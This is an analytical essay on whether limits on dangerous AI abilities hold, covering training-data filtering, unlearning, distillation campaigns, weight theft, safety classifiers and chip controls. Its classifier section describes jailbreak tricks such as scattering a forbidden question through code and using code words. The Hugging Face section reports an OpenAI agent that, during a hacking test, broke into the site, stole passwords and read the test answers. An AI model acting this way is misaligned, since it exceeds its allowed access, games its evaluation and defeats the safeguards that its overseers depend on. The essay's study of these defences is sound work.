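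They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text an attacker would need to retrain it to the level of an unfiltered model. It took 13 million tokens after ordinary unlearning and 92 million after SGTM. A strict filter also required 92 million, and a weaker one 85 million. Wikipedia's biology articles contained about 137 million tokens, so the attacker needed about two thirds as much biology text as the filter had kept out. Half of the text used in the attack was on other subjects, so the attack used about 5% as much text as the original dataset contained.

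That is a noticeable fraction of the original training, and far more than any safeguard added after training has required. But biology made up 3.7% of this model's data, and truly dangerous text is likely to be a smaller share of a real training set, so an attacker would have much less to replace. SGTM also made training about 5% to 6% less efficient.

With either method, a developer would delete the dangerous part before publishing the weights. The complete model would still exist on the developer's servers, where someone could steal it. A filtered model is safer in this respect, because no complete version exists unless the developer trains one separately.

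### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM and SGTM only work if the developer uses them from the beginning of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try something similar on a model that already has the knowledge. Their method, REX, is for models with many experts, like DeepSeek's V3. It copies the experts that the model uses more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. The developer then trains the copies on the dangerous text and the original experts only on ordinary text. After that, the developer deletes the copies and uses a standard unlearning method to remove any dangerous knowledge that remains.

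The results for the open-weight model Qwen3.5 show how much each step contributes:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Score on WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4% |
| Developer fine-tunes with the new experts attached, then deletes them | 42.8% |
| Someone fine-tunes the model after the deletion | 63.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8%, which is much better than the strongest rival method's 78.3% after the same fine-tuning. But that result requires the person doing the fine-tuning to have the new experts. People who download the public version don't have them, so the last row matters more for open-weight models.

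That last score is almost exactly what the model scored before unlearning. Fine-tuning probably undid the unlearning but could not restore what was lost with the deleted experts. A second model, Intern-S2, followed the same pattern, scoring 64.3% before unlearning and 64.6% after fine-tuning. The unlearning lasted better in the third, Gemma 4, which ended at 55.7%, well below its 70.2% before unlearning.

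So deleting the experts seems to remove some knowledge permanently, but on Qwen3.5 it removed only about a third of the score above guessing. The researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless data that excluded the life sciences, so deliberate training on dangerous biology would presumably restore more.

REX also damaged the models' knowledge of neighboring subjects. Biology and health make up 15% of the questions on the general-knowledge test, but they accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in the three models' scores. On these subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2%, compared with 85.8% for a version that had gone through only the unlearning step.

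### Facts, habits and skills

Leaving text out works best when the danger lies in precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, so it can't replace refusal training. Other researchers have tried filtering out toxic text, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be insulting or to go along with a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

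Advanced biology fits this description fairly well, though developers may have to remove a lot of it. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out a whole scientific field protects more durably than filtering out a niche topic. One likely reason is that a model can work out some of a narrow topic from related material. Removing more of that material makes the limit stronger, but it also makes the model less useful to doctors and students.

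Filtering is much less suited to hacking. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code and work out what it will do in unusual circumstances, and it learns this from ordinary programming. Defenders need the same skill to fix the flaw. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are so closely tied to useful ones.

Two of the more hopeful results above don't show whether the models could break into a computer. REX cut Qwen3.5's score on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2% with little loss of general knowledge, but the questions were multiple-choice. GRAM could separate cybersecurity from other subjects, but that result comes from predicting research papers. Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Maier described, is better evidence because the model had to write working attacks. Leaving some security data and tasks out of its training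 lowered its score by less than ten points.

Even in biology, filtering did not clearly work for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model that was about as good on general tests but hadn't had the same biology filtering. OpenAI trained away both models' refusals and expected o4-mini to do better on biology. Instead, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

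There are several possible explanations. OpenAI describes its filtering as "downsampling", which suggests that it reduced the amount of dangerous biology without removing all of it, and a capable model may need very little. One of the tests was about solving problems in virology experiments, where general biology and good reasoning help a lot. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, and they complain that developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

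The comparison is also less informative than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models differed in little except the filter. o4-mini and gpt-oss are different models, so other differences between them may have hidden an effect of the filter. Training a second gpt-oss-120b without the filter would have given a clearer answer, but would have required paying for another full training run.

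## Can a model's abilities be copied without its weights?

Others can obtain a model's abilities even if its developer never releases the weights. A rival with access to the model can train a new one on its answers. A thief who gets into the company's systems can steal the weights. Another developer can also work out how to produce the same ability without anything from the original developer.

### Learning from another model's answers

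Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The distiller sends the teacher a large set of prompts, collects the answers, and trains the student to predict them word by word. The student gets a larger penalty when it gives the teacher's next word a lower probability. The penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, if the student gave the word a 10% chance, and about 0.1 if it gave the word a 90% chance. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average penalty, so its answers become more like the teacher's.

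Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they can train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word. An outside customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked, so each answer carries less information.

Customers can make up for some of this by asking the model for more than answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave DeepSeek worked solutions to train on. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria so that its own model could learn by trial and error.

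A student model trained on a teacher model's answers picks up skills that show in those answers, such as writing code or using software tools. It doesn't learn what the prompts never draw out of the teacher, and a weak student may copy the teacher's style without gaining its skill.

Most of the teacher's safeguards aren't copied to the student. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so training on the teacher's answers doesn't reproduce them. The student can learn to refuse requests, but only if the distiller trains it on the teacher's refusals. Someone collecting solutions to programming problems will see few refusals and can delete those.

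Refusals do limit what the distiller can collect. If the teacher model refuses questions about how to grow a dangerous virus, the distiller gets no answers to train on. Like data filtering, refusals are probably much better at keeping specialized knowledge out of the copy than at keeping out hacking skills.

Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack the original's safeguards, but the evidence from finished models is indirect. US agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling American models. Its GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model did block some sensitive biology questions, but fewer than American models did. Z.ai could have trained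 GLM-5.2 to refuse more whether or not it used distillation, so these results mainly reflect the company's choices.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

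In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run a larger campaign, using 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

Even 29 million exchanges wouldn't replace pretraining. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 58 billion, about 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. A distiller therefore still has to build a capable model first. But 58 billion tokens is a lot for fine-tuning, about 190 times what O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, and could improve that model a great deal.

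The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to settle. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that distilling a leading model in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot had about five weeks. It could also have trained a mostly finished model on Fable's answers.

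*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that a Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited new designs, including a training method that he said got twice as much from the same data. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized the model's release, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance. Other researchers objected that the US government had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). China's government also rejected the accusation.

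In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, called distillation the core of their strategy and repeated the claim about K3. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Those dates can't be right, because both models came out after mid-2025 and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the two models for later versions of V3.

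OpenAI described a different method on September 30. It encrypts its models' step-by-step reasoning to hide it from users, but attackers copied the encrypted text from one conversation and got the model to decrypt it in another. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. OpenAI stopped the campaign on July 28 and fixed the flaw. It linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but published no evidence for this. Moonshot had launched K3 by mid-July, so this campaign can't explain much of that model's ability, though it could have contributed to K3.1 Pro.

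She Zongming, a commentator on the Chinese site Ifeng, argued that K3.1 Pro shows that Chinese models don't owe everything to distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American companies had tightened their defenses. This is a fair reply to the strongest version of the accusation, but it doesn't show how much distillation helped, since Moonshot could still have used answers it collected earlier.

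The evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale is fairly good, particularly the evidence from Anthropic, which rests on account records and network data. It is much less clear how much distillation helped them, and the accusers have commercial or political reasons to stress its benefits. In a July statement, Anthropic said that distillation could bring China's best models within a few months of America's but not level with them. That seems plausible, though a company that also does good research of its own could do better.

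### What it would take to steal the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model and doesn't have to guess which prompts will bring out its abilities. The thief needs access to a machine that holds the weights and a way to get a very large file out. Access could come from stolen passwords, a bribed employee, a software flaw or a visit to the data center.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five levels of security. Each level should stop the attackers in its row and in the rows above.

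| Level | Attackers | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | The most capable hacking organizations, mostly state agencies, on routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same organizations on their top priorities | Up to $1 billion |

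They thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced security meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers from stealing its weights. This security wasn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically target the company, so it was close to RAND's level 3 but fell short on insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 2 for models that could significantly help with biological weapons, and higher levels for those that could greatly speed up AI research, but recommending a level is a weaker claim than saying the company has reached it.

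One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief could copy a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 5.6 terabytes, in about 12 hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. At 10 megabits a second it would take 52 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. Compressing the file to 1.4 terabytes would cut this to 13 days, and the limit wouldn't stop someone who physically removed the storage drives.

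Stolen weights wouldn't always become public. A government would probably keep them to itself, so only one more group would have the model.

### When can others afford to build it?

If nobody steals or distills a model, others can still develop the same ability once it becomes cheap enough. Suppose training a model with some ability costs C today, and the cost of reaching that same ability falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it costs C/f^t. Setting this equal to a group's budget, B, gives

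t = ln(C/B) / ln f

A cost of $100 million takes about 4.2 years to fall to $1 million if it drops threefold a year, and 2 years if it drops tenfold. The wait depends on the logarithm of the ratio between cost and budget, so at the threefold rate a group with $10 million would still wait 2.1 years, half as long as a group with $1 million.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. A dollar also bought very roughly a third more computing each year, so f is about 3.8 and the $1 million group would wait about three and a half years. Halving times from 5 to 14 months would also fit the data, giving waits from a little over two years to just over five. Progress may also have sped up since 2023.

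The cost of running a model is separate from the cost of training it. *Open-weight models*, a page of studies by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models' performance within a year. So people can soon run comparable models at home, but someone still has to pay to train them. Using the fall in running costs as f would therefore underestimate how long independent developers have to wait.

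Costs that fall by a factor of 3.8 a year fall by only about 28% in three months. A developer three months behind the leader therefore can't owe much of its progress to the general fall in costs. It must be spending nearly as much as the leader, using its money better, or getting help from distillation. But if that developer publishes its weights, the group with $1 million can download the model instead of waiting three and a half years.

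### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several groups have measured the delay by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. The table combines estimates from Raschka, Epoch AI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzes 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | Abilities tested | Delay |
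|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

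Some of the differences come from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December 3, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. On a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it was three points below the leader in October (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points because they had improved (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

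It also isn't certain that open-weight models trail by more in cybersecurity than in general ability. Timing complicates the comparison, because Epoch AI's October study used GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, since Moonshot hadn't yet released K3.1 Pro's weights. Cybersecurity may still be harder to catch up in, partly because a real attack takes many steps and one mistake can ruin it. AISI found a smaller gap on narrow tasks than on long simulated attacks. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by less in hacking than in general ability. It placed the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

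The gap between public and private benchmarks is more worrying for anyone relying on the smaller numbers. Developers can practice on public questions, or train on them by accident when copies end up in the training data, which they can't easily do with private ones. If this explains the gap, public scores make open-weight models look several months more advanced than they are.

Benchmarks may also miss skills that come from having many users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead on work by AI agents by training directly on users' feedback, which someone who only downloads a model doesn't get. Closed developers may also have private models well ahead of anything they sell, as Raschka notes, so the true delay could be longer than a comparison with models on sale would show.

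Most people download open-weight models that are less capable than the leading ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of the downloads it tracked. Those models trail by much more than three months. This helps on the usage test, but a group that wants the most dangerous abilities will use the best model it can run.

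A model that is months behind the leading ones can also do serious harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

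## Which limits can be enforced from outside the model?

Z.ai can't stop anyone from using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, because it has published the weights. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can screen every request and close accounts. Governments can try to control the chips a model runs on, and websites can refuse to distribute the model. Fine-tuning can't remove these limits, but they only work while someone else controls something the user needs.

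### Two versions of one model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company didn't put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven partners with access, including Apple and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

On June 9, Anthropic launched a successor as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. If a classifier detects something related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began storing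 all traffic to both models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

Outsiders who were offered a reward spent over 1,000 hours trying to break the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers'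 technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days.

Anthropic could withdraw and repair the model quickly because it held the weights, but it was much less able to sort customers. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts it had complained of in February are another sign of this, since account bans and access tiers only work if the company knows who its customers are. The cloud companies that resell the model also have to cooperate.

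Vetting about 50 organizations is easier than vetting millions of users, so Anthropic has kept the two tiers. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A vetted organization can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password, but either would expose only an account, which Anthropic can close, rather than the model's weights.

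### How well the classifiers work

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for weaknesses in an older system, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers could hide a forbidden question by scattering its words through a computer program and asking the model to reassemble them. They could also have the model answer in code words, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The answer classifier did not receive the question, so it couldn't decode these substitutions.

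Such tricks often make the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two is a bad sign, because attackers can keep looking for one that reduces the model's performance less.

The researchers' solution was a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. They paid people to attack it with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The old system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the new one had two in 226,000, about half the rate. The difference could have been luck, since the old rate would have produced only about four failures in 226,000 queries. A later version had five in 569,000, where the old rate would have produced about eleven. That is stronger evidence, although the questions and rewards had changed by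 then.

Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the later version used two stages. A small classifier that needed about a third as much compute as the main one read all the traffic and passed the most suspicious 10% to the main classifier. Together they used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute the main classifier would have used alone. In the final version, the first stage is a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity, which the model produces anyway, so this stage adds almost no compute.

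The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. But expert attackers working outside the reward program had broken its two-stage predecessor, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

These figures are for a narrow subject. Fable 5's classifiers also cover hacking and much of biology, where harmful and harmless questions look alike. The classifiers interrupted many more people in these areas, and at launch they blocked almost all biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an update in August cut these interruptions by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5 still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or the design of new molecules, so professional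 biologists needed special access.

Other developers' filters may be much worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

### When the filters block the defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. It uploaded a malicious dataset, ran its own code on one of the company's servers, stole passwords and spread to other systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then wanted AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the hosted models they tried first blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable.

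The staff switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on their own machines. The model did in hours work that usually takes days, and no stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, who don't respect guardrails, and that open models are the fastest way to provide those abilities.

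Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue had an interest in this conclusion. The company's incident report is more careful. It recommends having a capable model ready to run in-house before an attack, and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The identity of the attacker complicates Delangue's argument. On July 21 OpenAI said that the agent was its own (Willison, 2026). It had been testing how well its models could hack, and the models broke into Hugging Face and read the test answers. The attacker was therefore neither a criminal using an open-weight model nor a customer who had tricked a hosted one, and safeguards aimed at customers offer little protection against a developer's own experiments.

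A filter that checks only the text of a request can't distinguish an attacker from someone investigating an attack, so the provider needs to know who is asking. According to the security company Vectra AI, OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program, which gives security workers a model with fewer restrictions. That should help next time, but only organizations that have already signed up will have access to the model when an attack starts.

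### Checking where a chip is

Governments can also limit AI by controlling advanced chips, which large models need and few companies make. Export rules already restrict where the best American chips may go, but smugglers get around them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

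A chip could help prove its location by replying to a message from a server at a known place and signing the reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 4 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometers and can't be in China. The round trip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Real networks are slower and less direct, so the method can identify a country but not a building, as a former engineer told TechSpot.

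*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Congressman Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions. The demonstrations make it hard to believe the method is infeasible, though they don't prove it would work reliably on millions of chips.

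Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to keep track of advanced chips. A 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee allowed several methods, including inspections, location checks by server, and signed statements from American companies that all their chips are accounted for. A company that chose signed statements might not have to change its chips.

Congress hadn't passed the bill by early December 2026. In July, according to a news report republished by Senator Banks's office, senators planned to attach it to the annual defense bill along with two others. One would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the other would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The idea gained support in November, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying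 for China. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an AI safety campaign group, who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%.

Even if the bill passes, a location check can't stop a smuggled chip from working. The draft avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves out consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, but officials would then know it had gone missing and could refuse the same buyer more chips. They would need enough staff to follow up, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

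### Licences that expire and weights that stay encrypted

A stronger version would make the chip depend on regular permission. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. With renewable licences, this could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a public key that it can use to check the licensing authority's signature.
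2. The authority sends the chip a signed licence to run for 90 days, say, or for a fixed number of calculations.
3. The chip checks the signature, counts down, and stops or slows when the licence runs out.

The owner can't forge a licence without the authority's private key. Disconnecting the chip doesn't help the owner either, because the chip then never gets a new licence. Satellite television cards similarly needed new keys to keep working. The chip would also need a counter that the owner can't reset and a way to reject old licences. The Chip Security Act includes none of this and leaves slowing chips down to a later study.

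Secure processors could protect the model itself. The developer would publish the weights only in encrypted form. Before running them, a chip would send the developer a signed report on its hardware and software, a step called attestation. If the report was acceptable, the developer would send a key that only that chip could use, and the chip would decrypt the weights inside protected memory. A hospital could then run the model in its own building without sending patient records to anyone, but it couldn't fine-tune away the model's refusals unless the approved software allowed it.

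Processors with a protected-memory mode, such as the H100, are already on sale. Gomes recommends this protection against people trying to extract a model. It has the same weakness as an encrypted film, though, because one person who extracts the decrypted weights from one chip can share them with everyone.

### What would stop the owner from tampering?

A chip's owner, like the owner of a games console, has physical possession of it for years. To fake a location check, the owner could extract the chip's secret key and put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would respond in the chip's place. To get around a licence, the owner could try to reset the counter or replace the software that reads it.

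Designers can keep the key inside the processor, make the device accept only software the manufacturer has signed, and surround the important parts with a mesh that wipes the key if anyone cuts it, and inspectors can look for damage. The Xbox One used the first two defenses and lasted 12 years. Nvidia's mining limiter relied on signed software too, but the company broke it by signing the wrong driver. A safe design therefore also depends on the manufacturer's staff not making mistakes or stealing the signing keys.

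If each chip has a different key, extracting one key removes the limits on only that chip. Somebody who wants to train a large model on 2,000 smuggled chips would have to repeat the work 2,000 times, unless the design has a flaw that software can exploit on all of them. Chip controls therefore look most promising against large training runs. They are much less useful against someone stripping the safeguards from a model, which can take a few minutes on one machine. Gomes suggests that chips could log training runs and limit unapproved ones, but a job that small would be very hard to distinguish from millions of harmless ones.

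Chip controls also need every important manufacturer to take part, and Huawei has no reason to build American licences into its own chips. The controls also can't restrict the advanced chips already in use.

### Websites, licences and courts

Websites that host models can remove weights from their collections and supervise any models they run themselves. Supervision should be easier, because a site that runs a model has the same control over it as any other provider. Hugging Face, for example, lets users build small apps, called Spaces, that run on the site.

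AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) suggests that Hugging Face was hardly using this control. Of the requests the researchers monitored in image-editing apps, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. The site's rules forbid intimate images of people who haven't consented, but only 3% of the apps the researchers audited showed any sign of checking their output. When the researchers asked nine leading models to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, seven did. In August the researchers built a prototype that automatically finds apps capable of this, so the site could probably do far more at modest cost.

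Takedowns of weights are less effective. A site can automatically recognize an exact copy of a banned file, but changing a single number in the weights produces a file that no longer matches. Users can also download the files from another site or share them directly with one another. A site in another country may have no legal duty to remove them. A takedown would last only if every large host in every country cooperated.

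Licences have similar problems, and some don't restrict misuse at all. According to Forkast, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use as long as the copyright notice stays in place. Meta's licence did prohibit military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models anyway. An American company would have trouble enforcing a contract against them.

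Liability is more promising against businesses. Gomes notes that under the European Union's revised product liability rules, a company that offers a modified model may have to pay for harm the model causes. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a company that sells access to an uncensored model to add filters, but it will matter much less to an anonymous volunteer.

European rules also don't cover many of the people who alter models. Somebody who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing refusals needs so little computing that Gomes expects it not to count. A better test would be based on what the altered model can do, though regulators would still have to find the person responsible.

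### The hardware needed for the largest models

For now, the best open-weight models are too large for most people to run at home. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes, which requires at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is 1.4 terabytes and requires at least 18. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, GLM-5.2 would cost $20 an hour to run and Kimi K3.1 Pro $36, not counting the extra memory the models use while running.

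Companies that rent out computers can check who is paying, and could refuse customers who hide their identity. To find out whether a customer is running an altered model, they would have to look at what is on the machines.

The barrier is also getting lower. According to figures Gomes cites from Stanford University's AI Index, hardware costs are falling by about 30% a year, which would bring the $36 down to about $12 in three years. Smaller models are improving too, and the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. An ability that needs 18 chips today may therefore need only one within a few years, so a limit based on hardware costs protects against the newest abilities only briefly.

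### Concentrated power and surveillance

Outside controls give power to whoever runs them. In June, an order from one government cut off customers all over the world from Fable 5 for 19 days. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Everyone else has to rely on foreign companies or download a model that runs on local machines. He argues that restricting open-weight models without offering an alternative would deepen this dependence and push users toward unsupervised services.

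Monitoring is intrusive as well. Some outside evaluators refused to run their private test questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic would store them for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic says it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, logs every time an employee looks at it, and doesn't train models on it. Customers mostly have to trust the company to do these things.

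The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that location checks on chips protect privacy and would let the United States approve more exports, because officials could be more confident about where the chips end up. A check that reveals only which country a chip is in does seem a small intrusion, especially when the chip is in a commercial data center rather than somebody's home.

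Expiring licences are harder to defend because whoever issues them could switch off a foreign hospital's computers during a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole the signing key might let everyone's chips run without limit. Gomes proposes that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee AI hardware. That would make it harder for one country to abuse the system, but the United States and China, which together have about 90% of the world's AI computing power, would both have to agree to it.

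## How much time does a limit buy, and what can be done with it?

Video game publishers expect hackers to break their copy protection eventually. Many pay for it anyway, because a game earns most of its money soon after launch. The Austrian company Denuvo sells one of the toughest systems for PC games. According to heise's *Games*, the economist William Volckmann measured what it was worth by studying 86 Denuvo games released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

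When hackers cracked a game soon after launch, piracy reduced its total revenue by about 20%, according to TechSpot. At that rate, a game that would otherwise have earned $10 million would lose about $2 million if it were cracked in the first week. The loss was smaller the longer the protection held, and a crack after twelve weeks cost the publisher practically nothing.

Volckmann could estimate this because the timing of the cracks looked random. He found no link between how quickly a game was cracked and its price or user ratings. If hackers had always cracked the most popular games first, he couldn't have separated the effect of the crack from the effect of popularity. He had to estimate sales from the number of reviews. He also compared early cracks with late ones rather than protected games with unprotected ones, so the 20% leaves out any customers who refuse to buy a game because it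 has Denuvo. He sees little reason to keep the protection for more than three months, and several big publishers do remove it after the launch period.

Those twelve weeks are also becoming harder to get. In 2026 hackers found a single method that bypasses recent versions of Denuvo in many games, and in May one hacker cracked a new Lego Batman game on the day it came out.

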